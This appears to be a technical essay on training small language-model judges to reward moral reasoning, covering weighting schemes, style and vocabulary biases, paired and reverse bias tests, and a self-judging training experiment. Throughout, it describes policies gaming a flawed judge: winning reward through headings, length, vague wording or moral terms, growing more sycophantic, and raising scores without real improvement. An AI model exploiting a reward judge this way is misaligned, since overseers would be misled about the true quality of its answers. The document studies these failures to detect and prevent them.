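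Huang and colleagues' method moves weight during training from criteria the policy already meets to those it doesn't. This raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed sum, but it could be dangerous for a criterion like C6. Suppose C6 and C3 both start at 3 points, and the policy's answers score 95% of the maximum on C6 and 50% on C3. The method's standard setting would then make C6 worth about a hundredth as much as C3, so an answer that advised deception would lose almost no reward for it.

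Using a veto also means taking a moral position. With a veto on C6, deceiving the patient counts as wrong whatever the circumstances, whereas the MoReBench experts tried to avoid claims that many moral philosophers reject. A veto is easier to justify for advice that nearly every theory would condemn in the case at hand, such as abandoning the sick climber to finish the study. Since violations of that kind should be rare, a developer could have a larger model confirm each one before the veto applies. If the small judge flagged 5% of the 2,048 answers in a training step, the larger model would need to give about 100 extra verdicts, which would cost roughly two dollars at GPT-5's price. The larger model would catch false alarms, but not violations the small judge had missed.

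## Testing whether length, layout and moral vocabulary change the verdict

If someone adds headings and moral terms to Answer B in the nurse example, the small judge may credit it with C3 even though the reasoning is no better. B would then score 14/14 even with correct weights, because the error is in the verdict on C3.

A judge can learn this habit even from accurate labels. Suppose half of the training answers meet C3, and 80% of those have headings, compared with 20% of the rest. A judge that credits C3 whenever it finds headings will match 80% of the teacher's labels. This kind of rule is called a shortcut. Headings are easy to detect, while C3 requires the judge to find what the answer says about two people and decide whether one point bears on the other. The judge will probably learn the shortcut first, and then only the 20% of labels that the shortcut gets wrong will train it to assess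 the reasoning. If the teacher is also too generous to answers with headings, the shortcut will match even more of the labels.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found imbalances of this kind in 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair used lists, people had preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had preferred it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote other answers to increase one of five features: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A slight preference in the training labels may therefore become much stronger in the reward model.

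### When a surface feature should count

Headings may legitimately earn an answer C5. A surface feature is a harmful shortcut only when it changes a verdict it has no bearing on. Before testing, the developer should write down which verdicts each change could legitimately affect. For the nurse rubric, the list might look like this:

| Change to the answer | Verdicts that may change |
|---|---|
| Adding headings | C5 |
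| Padding with repetition | C5, if the steps become harder to follow |
| Adding hedges | C3 or C6, if the explanation or the advice becomes weaker |
| Naming a moral theory | None |
| Adding "duty" or "dignity" | None, unless the word brings in a new consideration |

The list depends on the rubric. Naming a theory could matter for the *MoReBench* dilemmas in which an answer has to reason within one.

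Human preferences about layout also vary. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but this alone doesn't show a severe bias, because people preferred it about as often as the reward models did. *Judging the Judges*, Sadman Kabir Soumik's comparison of ways to reduce judges' biases, found a larger gap between people and models. Two people comparing the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points, preferred markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five judges, all large models, preferred it 73 to 97% of the time. The developer therefore needs human verdicts on the kind of answers the judge will score.

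### The paired test

In a paired test, the developer changes only one surface feature of each answer. A language model might, for example, add headings to 200 answers. People who don't know the judge's verdicts then compare the two versions of each answer and discard any pair in which the reasoning changed. The judge scores both versions in separate calls, and the developer counts the pairs whose verdicts differ.

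When a language model rewrites a text to change one feature, it also tends to tidy the grammar and word choice. To allow for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had the model rewrite each answer to add the feature being tested, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so both versions had been tidied.

Hedges and moral vocabulary need the closest human check. "The patient's claim may outweigh the colleague's fear" is a weaker claim than "the patient's claim outweighs the colleague's fear", so a judge could be right to give them different verdicts. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses the term "vocabulary trap" for the hypothetical case in which incidental wording changes a model's moral verdict or its reasons while everything morally relevant stays the same. It proposes testing for the trap with matched paraphrases whose moral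 equivalence has been independently assessed.

Suppose the judge gives these verdicts on C3 for the 200 pairs:

| | With headings: met | With headings: unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Without headings: met | 96 | 4 |
| Without headings: unmet | 18 | 82 |

Only the 22 changed verdicts bear on whether headings favor one verdict over the other. If they didn't, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 is:

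$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{22}{k}\frac{1}{2^{22}}=\frac{2\times 9{,}109}{4{,}194{,}304}\approx 0.004$$

Adding headings changed the C3 verdict from fail to pass for 18 of the 100 answers that had failed, and from pass to fail for 4 of the 100 that had passed. Chance alone would rarely produce such a result. The effect is moderate, since a net gain of 14 passes in 200 answers raises the average score by 0.07 × 3 = 0.21 points out of 14. But a policy can add headings to every answer with little effort, so training could easily exploit even a small average gain.

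When a developer runs many tests, a chance result is more likely to look significant. Checking five features against six criteria takes 30 tests, and a simple correction lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. The result above would no longer count as significant. Naming the most important combinations in advance, such as headings and C3, partly avoids this problem. A small sample, on the other hand, can miss a real effect. With 50 pairs and a split of 5 to 1, p is 0.22, even though headings change verdicts about as often as before.

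The exact test also misses changes that cancel out. If adding headings changed 18 verdicts from unmet to met and 18 from met to unmet, p would be 1, even though 36 verdicts had changed while the reasoning in each answer stayed the same. The developer should therefore compare the total number of changes with the number that occur when the judge scores the unchanged answers twice.

### How biased are small judges?

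Bharadwaj and colleagues' study is the closest available measurement for small judges, because three of its four reward models have fewer than 10 billion parameters (2, 3 and 8 billion). For each feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, the researchers built 100 pairs of responses and had three people judge each pair. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

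The vagueness result is the most worrying for ethics, because a vague answer can touch on every consideration without connecting any of them. But the result partly reflects a change in content, since the rewrites replaced specific claims with general ones. These reward models also gave one overall score. A judge that checks a stated criterion might be less likely to favor vague answers, because the criterion specifies what to look for.

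Other studies found little or no bias toward length. Lin's exam study found none. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in two answers' length and the judge's choice. The correlation was 0.001 for the smallest judge, Qwen3 8B. But the paper compared answers that already differed in quality, and used only one set of judging instructions. If the longer answers were often worse, a preference for length could stay hidden, a problem that a paired rewrite avoids.

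Soumik paired answers with rewrites that were about 2.8 times as long but added no substance, and judges differed in which version they favored. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer version more often than the shorter one, by 44 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter version by 12 points. A developer can't assume that a new judge will have the same length bias as the last one, or have one at all. *MoReBench*'s length correction, which divides the total score by length, would not correct the individual verdicts.

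Even invisible layout changes can affect a judge's scores. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software built at the RAND Corporation that tests judges by editing answers, for example by paraphrasing them, lengthening them or changing them so that the correct verdict flips. Some edits change only blank lines, spaces and indentation. In trials with four large judges, these layout changes tended to disturb scores more than paraphrasing did, both on student essays and on a test of harmful content. The judges were also less reliable when grading essays from 1 to 6 than when giving yes-or-no verdicts, which is a point in favor of atomic criteria. Each test used only about ten texts, so the comparison is rough.

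A judge model can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B nearly always repeated its verdicts, but it chose the answer in one particular position 69% of the time.

### The reverse test

A judge that gave every answer the same verdict would pass every paired test, so the reverse test damages the reasoning and keeps the style. Suppose Answer A says: "The colleague's fear of punishment counts for less than the patient's claim, because the patient can't act on an error that nobody reveals." The damaged version might read: "The colleague's fear of punishment matters, and so does the patient's claim, because both people deserve respect." This version has a similar length and tone and still contains "because", but C3 should change to unmet because it no longer explains how one interest bears on the other.

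*C2-Faith* (2026) used this design on mathematical reasoning. A language model replaced one step in a correct solution with a plausible but illogical one, for example by reversing a comparison, and all three judges caught 79.8% of the replacements. Damage to moral reasoning may be harder to detect, because the second sentence about the colleague contains no outright error.

Fluent reasoning can hide an answer's faults from a judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weak judges were more easily misled than strong ones when an answer came with its chain of reasoning. Inserting facts that broke up the flow of the reasoning made almost all the judges stricter, but not Llama3-8B. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on long research reports and found that verbosity often swayed them. Letting the judge reason first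 did not fully solve the problem, because its reasoning could mask broken links between claims and their support.

Style does not explain every bad verdict. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 72 student mathematics solutions to which a judge had given badly wrong scores. After the solutions were rewritten in a standard format, the judge's scores were still badly wrong for 88.9% of them. The errors came mostly from the judge's difficulty in following the students' reasoning.

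Running both tests on the same answers shows how style and reasoning interact. The table gives invented figures for how often a judge credits C3:

| | Plain prose | With headings |
|---|---|---|
| Connection between the interests present | 70% | 77% |
| Connection removed | 30% | 55% |

In plain prose, the connecting passage raises the chance of credit by 40 percentage points, so its effective weight is 3 × 0.40 = 1.2. With headings, it raises the chance by only 22 points, which lowers the effective weight to 0.66. Headings therefore nearly halve the reward for connecting the interests, although they add little to an answer that already does so.

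People need to check the damaged versions too. Dev and colleagues accepted their software's rewrites of short texts unchanged, but when they tried using it to add a violation to each of 16 long transcripts, they had to edit 14 of the results.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

Developers normally test a judge on examples they held out of its training. If those examples contain the same shortcut as the training data, the judge will pass. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives an extreme example from outside ethics. Its judges read the log of an AI agent playing a text-based game and had to identify the step where the agent went wrong.

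Each log in the benchmark contained a deliberately inserted error, and the insertion process left no written reasoning after the faulty step. In 310 of 311 logs, a program could find the error by picking the last step that contained any reasoning. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these labels, with two random starts each, and tested them on tasks they had not seen. They then filled the empty fields after the error with ordinary reasoning about the game, leaving the error in place.

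| Judge | Accuracy on original logs | Accuracy after added text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tuned | 100.0%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, and the others lost at most 9. On the original logs, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge had scored 41 points higher than GPT-4.1. Rewording the faulty step made almost no difference to the fine-tuned judges, so a developer who tested only wording would have missed the problem. At most 8.4% of their previously correct answers moved to the new last step with reasoning, so a developer who looked only for answers that follow the cue would have missed it too.

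The cue here was almost perfect, and all the logs came from one game and one way of inserting errors. Ethics labels are unlikely to contain a cue this reliable, so the losses would probably be smaller. But an imperfect shortcut can be harder to notice, because the judge's accuracy doesn't look suspiciously high.

Two of Xu and Gao's other checks would work for an ethics rubric. First, a developer can train a simple classifier to predict the teacher's verdicts on C3 from length, headings and moral vocabulary alone. If the classifier does well, the labels contain a potential shortcut. Second, the developer can measure the small judge's accuracy on the answers the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the classifier matches 80% of the labels, and the judge is right on 95% of those answers but only 55% of the others. The judge would do barely better than guessing where surface features mislead, but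 its overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87%, the same figure that Zhang and colleagues report for their ethics judge on real-world dilemmas.

### Moral words and judges that read activations

Moral vocabulary is weak evidence of moral reasoning, because even small models produce it readily. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models on six dilemmas. In 86% of the responses, the language matched the two highest stages of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which stress principles over rules and approval. The smallest models also used this language at high rates, although most people's responses fall at a lower stage.

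Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) show in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that a detector reading a model's internal activations, like the probe Xie and colleagues trained, can easily end up tracking a word rather than moral content. They studied 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For seven of these, they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. Between 37 and 222 features in each set seemed to separate moral prompts from neutral ones.

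The moral prompts all ended in "is morally". In one small Llama model, the average activation of the supposedly moral features was 0.150 on these prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. Activation on the moral prompts fell to 0.007 when the researchers changed the last word to "typically", and activation on the neutral prompts rose to 0.096 when they ended those with "morally". The pattern held across all the feature sets. For example, the features responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" almost as strongly as to a phrase about someone's conduct.

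The models may still represent more than words. The attention heads that mattered most for moral answers also handled judgments about manners, prudence, taste and evidence, with or without the word "morally". The models could also tell these standards apart. When Liga and colleagues asked the models what kind of matter a phrase was about, their top choice agreed with human annotators on 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

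A probe could therefore learn to use either the word or the content, depending largely on its training labels. The features also responded mainly to the word at the position where the researchers read them, and "morally speaking" at the start of a sentence hardly activated them. Xie and colleagues' probe reads the last token of the prompt, so a moral word in the middle of a long answer may have less influence than these results suggest. Liga and colleagues tested short phrases, not judges scoring answers, so a developer would still need to run the vocabulary test on the probe itself.

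### Visible criteria are easier to judge and to satisfy

Judges can rely more on impressions when a criterion leaves much to interpretation. In May 2026, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compared six judges, none of them small, on six yes-or-no criteria. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the English responses. This measure is similar to kappa but works for more than two raters.

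| Criterion | Requests about violence, crime and similar harms | Advice in regulated fields and automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Explains its decision | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Is safe | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Is culturally sensitive | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The judges agreed best on refusal, which is usually plain from the text. The refusal score for advice was only 0.40 because almost none of those responses were refusals, though raw agreement was 99.8%. On whether the advice was safe, the judges agreed no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of it as unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. This disagreement comes from different standards, so changing the style of the responses would not remove it.

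Each judge also scored ten rewrites of every advice response. Its verdicts on refusal were again more consistent than those on most other criteria. Part of the inconsistency may be justified, because some rewrites made the endorsement stronger or more cautious and people did not thoroughly check that the meaning stayed the same. The judge Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at detecting appropriate content than at detecting omissions. In the nurse example, such a judge would tend to give credit for C3 to an answer that never connects the interests.

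Formal criteria can account for much of the gap in total scores even when people do the scoring. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three Korean language and literature students scored 30 essays on 16 criteria. Essays by language models averaged 71.8 points out of 100, and school students' essays averaged 53.4. Spelling and appropriate register accounted for 44.7% of the gap. The models' essays received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. The school students had the highest or joint-highest average on creativity and natural phrasing, but the raters agreed poorly on those criteria.

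These figures describe one small sample with only six student essays, and the readers had helped design the rubric after learning who wrote some earlier essays. The figures still illustrate a problem that no paired test would find. The readers may have applied the formal criteria correctly, but the rubric gave half its points to expression. Early in training, a policy can gain points most easily on criteria like these. Once every answer meets them, they stop affecting GRPO's comparison, which then depends on the criteria that raters apply least consistently.

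### Training a shortcut away

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced some biases by adding training pairs in which a plain good answer beat a worse answer with more of the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the models had not overvalued lists before this training. A developer should therefore correct only the biases that a test has found.

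Using more teacher models won't necessarily remove a small judge's bias toward length or layout. Zhao and colleagues trained a small judge on labels from three large models and kept a label only when all three agreed and their choice stayed the same after the reports were reordered. This removes many random errors, but it would not remove a preference for long or tidy reports that all three teachers share.

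For C3, the developer needs training answers that cover all four combinations of connection (sound or missing) and style (plain or polished). Adding only polished answers that fail C3 could teach the judge to penalize headings, which is another shortcut. The C5 labels should match people's verdicts on each version.

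## What happened when a small model judged its own moral arguments

Testing a judge on fixed answers can reveal its faults, but not what a policy will learn from it. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind studied the trained policy. They rewarded a small language model for arguing well about moral dilemmas, with the model judging its own arguments. They expected that learning to argue better would also make it a better judge. After training, its verdicts depended less on the order of the options, but it still tended to side with whoever told the story and was slightly worse at identifying the moral of a fable.

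The judge used a general list of argument qualities instead of an expert ethics rubric, and it was not trained on a teacher judge's labels. The experiment, published in October 2026, is therefore only indirect evidence about distilled ethics judges.

### Dilemmas without a compromise

A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, read passages from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* and extracted 185 dilemmas. It also wrote the facts of each case (*P*) and the two duties (*D*₁ and *D*₂) as logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checked three conditions:

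$$P\wedge D_1 \text{ is possible},\qquad P\wedge D_2 \text{ is possible},\qquad P\wedge D_1\wedge D_2 \text{ is impossible}$$

Suppose a man can feed a starving child only by stealing bread. One duty requires him to steal if the child is starving, and the other forbids stealing. He can fulfill either duty but not both, so the case passes the check. Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. Without this check, the policy might have earned rewards by proposing easy compromises.

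In their instructions to the extracting model, the researchers included a similar bread theft as a worked example, but they listed the theft itself among the facts. The duty not to steal, by itself, then contradicts the facts, so the example would fail the second condition.

The solver checks only the formulas, not whether they match the story. In the nurse's case, a model could encode the duties as telling the patient and not telling the patient. The case would pass, even though the nurse could speak to the colleague first and then tell the patient. The formulas also can't express that one duty outweighs the other, so the reward for a particular resolution depends entirely on the judge.

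The researchers paired each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. In each of the 780 resulting prompts, they told the policy to resolve the dilemma strictly within one framework.

### A tournament of eight answers

The policy was Gemma-4 E4B, which the researchers call a 4B model. It has 8 billion total parameters, of which 4.5 billion count as "effective", so it falls within the usual range for a small judge. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

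The judging prompt contains 15 questions, 14 about particular qualities of an argument and one about its overall quality. The questions on logic ask whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Those on rhetoric cover clarity, credibility, emotional appeal and similar qualities. Those on dialectic ask whether the argument helps to resolve the issue, for example by answering likely objections. The judge considers all 15, then reports a preference for each of logic, rhetoric and dialectic, and an overall preference. Only the overall preference affects the reward. This is implicit aggregation, and because the prompt gives no weights, weighting drift can't be measured against a written standard.

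The researchers used the wins, losses and ties to estimate a strength *s* for each answer. In their model, answer *i* beats answer *j* with this probability:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j}},\qquad \nu>1$$

The constant ν leaves room for ties. If ν were 2, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie the rest of the time. The advantage of each answer is then:

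$$r_i=s_i-0.3\,z_i,\qquad A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

Here *z* is how many standard deviations longer the answer is than the group's average. The second formula compares each answer's reward with the average of the other seven. Unlike the standard GRPO formula, it doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so small differences in reward have only a small effect on training. The researchers computed these updates from the visible answers only, masking the thinking that preceded them.

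### How well the judge matched people

To validate the judge, the researchers used 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments on 15 topics. Crowd workers had already rated the arguments, and the higher-rated one in each pair counted as better. The 4B judge and Gemma-4 31B compared every pair in both orders. A pair counted as resolved if the judge preferred the same argument both times.

| | 4B judge | 31B judge |
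|---|---|---|
| Pairs left unresolved | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| Agreement with people on resolved pairs | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Resolved and in agreement, out of all pairs | 52% | 72% |

The two judges' figures in the second row are almost equal, but each covers only the pairs that judge resolved, and the 4B judge may have left more of the hard ones unresolved. The last row, calculated from the other two, shows a gap of 20 percentage points. Both judges did much better when people clearly preferred one argument. The 4B judge's agreement on resolved pairs was 93.3% in those cases and 55.0% when the ratings were close.

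The researchers also compared the 31B judge with three experts on another set of arguments, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers report no such comparison for the 4B judge, which gave the rewards.

Because the judge and the policy shared the same weights, training the policy also changed the judge. On pairs that it resolved both before and after training, its agreement with people barely moved, from 82.4% to 82.2%. But the share of pairs it left unresolved rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. A developer who checked only agreement on resolved pairs would have missed this increase.

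### Did the judge reward style over substance?

The validation suggested that the small judge might be rewarding arguments for how they sounded. On the human-written arguments, its overall preference matched its rhetoric preference in 93.7% of the pairs with a clear overall winner, compared with 90.0% for dialectic and 82.4% for logic. For the 31B judge, logic matched most often (98.6%) and rhetoric least often (88.7%).

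The pattern was different on the policy's own answers. Across 144 groups, the average rank correlation with the overall reward was 0.94 for dialectic, 0.68 for logic and 0.53 for rhetoric. A developer who looked only at the human-written arguments would have expected rhetoric to have the most influence on training.

That result doesn't show that the judge rewarded substance. A dialectic preference is the judge's answer to a question about reasonableness, which a confident tone could have influenced. Rhetoric may also have correlated less with the reward because the eight answers came from one model and were about equally well written. And since the judge reported all four preferences together, a correlation of 0.94 could be a sign of criterion collapse. Editing the answers to change one quality at a time would help separate these explanations.

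The reward did favor some features of style. Before the length penalty, longer answers tended to win, even though the judging prompt prohibited considering length. Answers with more words like "must" and "should" also earned slightly higher rewards. Such words may come with better arguments, so this result is also compatible with a judge that responds to both style and substance.

### What the policy learned to write

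The policy saw every prompt twice, so the researchers could compare its later answers with its earlier ones. Of the 101 text features they measured, 58 changed in the same direction in all three training runs.

Use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, but by only 0.26 standard deviations after adjusting for answer length. Concessions such as "although" and "even if" became less common. "Because" also became less common, while words like "thus" became more common. In the nurse's case, an early answer might say that the patient should know, although the colleague's fear is understandable. A later one might say that the nurse must tell the patient.

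C3 rewards connecting the two people's interests, and an answer that drops the concession may also drop that connection. But a writer can weigh two interests without using "although", so counting words can't show whether the policy stopped weighing them. Most of the answers also used "can" and "may" more often, which is evidence against the idea that the policy had simply become dogmatic.

Answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty compares each answer with the others in its group, so answers of 700, 800 and 900 words receive the same penalties as answers of 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200. It can stop the longest answer in a group from winning because of its length, but all the answers can still get longer together.

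The style changed similarly under all five frameworks. In answers to Kantian prompts, Kantian terms fell from 21.9 to 18.9 per 1,000 words, so the policy was not being rewarded for repeating a theory's vocabulary.

### More consistent, but no more valid

A moral judgment is consistent if it stays the same when something morally irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options. It is valid, in the researchers' sense, if it withstands the user's premises and matches a reference answer where one exists. A model that always sided with the person telling the story would be consistent when the options were reordered, but its judgments would be worthless. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that tests that change irrelevant details are better at detecting failures than at certifying success.

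The researchers tested consistency on scenarios from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). In 680 of these, such as one about whether to tell a white lie, the right choice isn't obvious. The policy judged each scenario twice, with the two options in opposite orders.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested validity using advice posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Each conflict is told from two sides, and a model shows moral sycophancy if it clears the person asking in both versions. In one example, a 15-year-old is angry that a parent went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other version the parent asks about the same evening.

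Another measure, framing acceptance, counts answers that adopt a questionable assumption in the user's message. In an example from *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a longboarder who was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. An answer that offers only tips on courage accepts the assumption that the fear is a problem.

The last test came from *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), which collects 709 fables with five possible morals each. In one, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf refuses to pay the promised reward. The correct moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." A wrong option about gratitude turning pain into promise uses themes from the story but misses its point.

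The table compares the model before and after training. It also shows the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, chosen either at random or to discourage the fault in question.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, random examples | Untrained, targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
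| Hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | no matched test | no matched test |

Training more than halved the share of verdicts that depended on the order, but four random examples reduced it even more without training. This kind of consistency seems easy to produce. A developer who measured only order effects would have counted the random examples as an improvement, even though they also made the model accept the user's framing far more often.

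Moral sycophancy hardly changed. The absolute rate is hard to interpret because sometimes neither person is at fault. For example, the teenager's anger and the parent's evening out could both be reasonable. The rate also depends on how people access a model. Klem and Peters found moral sycophancy in 82.3% of cases when they used DeepSeek's model through its developer interface and in 43.0% when they used its consumer website.

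The figures for framing are the least certain, because each model scored its own answers. When Gemma-4 31B scored the same answers, it rated 54.3% as accepting the framing before training and 58.6% after. Both judges' scores show acceptance rising, but at very different rates of occurrence. The small judge may have missed most cases, or the larger one may have applied the criterion too broadly.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts will reason from whatever premises the prompt supplies. The training prompts could have encouraged this because they presented each dilemma as fact and called for a resolution, so questioning the description would have brought little extra reward. One of the judge's 15 questions is whether the audience would accept the argument's framing, which might also favor answers that leave the user's assumptions unchallenged.

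The lower score on fables amounts to about 22 more wrong answers out of 709. It is stronger evidence than the framing result because it doesn't depend on a judge. But identifying a fable's moral also takes careful reading, so the score may have dropped because the policy's reading comprehension got worse, even if its moral judgment did not.

### Two variations on the training

The researchers repeated the training, changing one thing each time. In the first variation, they removed the masking, so the updates also applied to the policy's thinking. In the second, they replaced the dilemmas from novels with ones written by a language model.

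Both variations were about as consistent under reordering as the main run, but moral sycophancy was 3.7 percentage points higher without masking and 4.6 points higher with the synthetic dilemmas. In both, the policy became more consistent without getting better at moral judgment.

Removing the masking weakened the change in style and recovered 2.1 points of the accuracy lost on fables, but it also made framing acceptance 5.8 points higher than in the main run. The 31B judge's scores showed a similar increase. The policy produced longer reasoning on the advice posts but didn't challenge the user's assumptions more often.

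The synthetic dilemmas produced most of the same style changes at nearly full strength, so the nineteenth-century novels can't be their main source. The reward is a more likely cause.

### What remains untested

The researchers ran each version of the training only once. Their error margins account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so differences of a few points between versions could be partly due to chance. The overall pattern is more credible because it appeared in all three runs.

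No run used a fixed judge or a larger one, so the changes in style could come from the model judging its own work, from its small size, or from rewarding argument quality in general. A run with Gemma-4 31B as the judge would help separate these causes. No person graded the policy's arguments, so we also don't know whether they improved. Moral judgment didn't improve, but the experiment tested whether better arguments would improve it only if the arguments did get better.

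Zhang and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison, because their distilled ethics judge stayed fixed while it scored the policies. With their best training algorithm, a 7-billion-parameter policy's average score on real-world dilemmas rose from 0.37 to 0.67. But they didn't test whether its verdicts depended on the order of the options or on who was telling the story, so the same problem could exist despite the higher scores.

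A similar gap is easier to see in mathematics, where answers can be checked. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about school mathematics, using a format that suppressed its reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

### Rewarding moral reasoning with simple rules

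A developer can score answers with fixed rules instead of a judge model. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics, with a separate run for each. They used ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues, and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the action that each framework recommends. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the labelled action, lost 1 point for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the framework's keywords it used, up to 2 points.

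The cap prevents keywords from making up for a wrong choice. An answer with the wrong action and every keyword gets 1 point, while one with the right action and no keywords gets 3. But keywords can still decide the comparison when all the answers choose the same action. Suppose four answers choose the utilitarian option. One uses seven utilitarian terms without weighing anything and gets 5 points. Another weighs the outcomes carefully but uses only two of the terms, so it gets 3.6. Training would favor the first answer, and keywords would decide more comparisons as the policy learned to choose the right action.

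An and Du tested the policies on 50 new scenarios. They scored each policy's alignment with the three frameworks relative to one another, so the three scores always add up to 1. The utilitarian policy's score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological policy's score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics did not raise the virtue ethics score above its starting value of 0.586.

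An and Du compute these scores by passing the shares of decisions through a softmax function, which can magnify small differences. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, for example, shares of 60%, 50% and 50% would become scores of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. An and Du also report the best score each policy reached on the test scenarios during training, which makes the results look better than a fixed stopping point would. The deontological policy, for instance, peaked halfway through training and then declined.

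The results suggest that simple rules can teach a small model to apply a framework's choices to new cases. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) distinguishes this form of consistency from the question of which framework to adopt. The test measured only the model's actions, so it doesn't establish that the reasoning supports the choice. An and Du acknowledge that keywords may miss moral nuance, and suggest learned evaluators as one possible replacement. Such an evaluator could recognize careful weighing that uses none of the listed words, but it could also reward a confident tone, which a keyword rule would ignore.

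## Checking the reward against a stronger judge during training

A small judge can pass every test on fixed answers and still fail in training, because training changes the answers it has to judge. GRPO makes highly rewarded answers more likely, including those the judge overrates. Suppose a vague sentence about balancing both interests earns the 3 points for C3 as reliably as a real explanation does. If the policy produces the vague sentence more easily, later answers will contain such sentences more often and real explanations less often.

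In the table, the policy's answers meet 40% of the criteria throughout training, and the judge misses 5% of those. At first the judge also passes 20% of the unmet criteria, but training moves the policy towards wording that gets half of them passed.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria truly met | 40% | 40% |
| Unmet criteria the judge passes | 20% | 50% |
| Criteria the judge credits | 50% | 68% |
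| Credits that are wrong | 24% | 44% |
| Verdicts that are right | 86% | 68% |

Before training, the judge correctly credits 38% of all criteria and wrongly credits 12%, so 24% of the credits it gives (12/50) are wrong. Yet 86% of its verdicts are right, about the same as the 87% agreement Zhang and colleagues reported for their ethics judge. During training, the reward rises by more than a third, but the answers don't improve.

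### Errors that training can find

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly in mathematics and coding. They concluded that an error's frequency matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it. Random errors mostly slow learning. If ρ⁺ is the share of unmet criteria that the judge passes and ρ⁻ is the share of met criteria that it misses, random errors multiply the useful reward difference between answers by:

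$$J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

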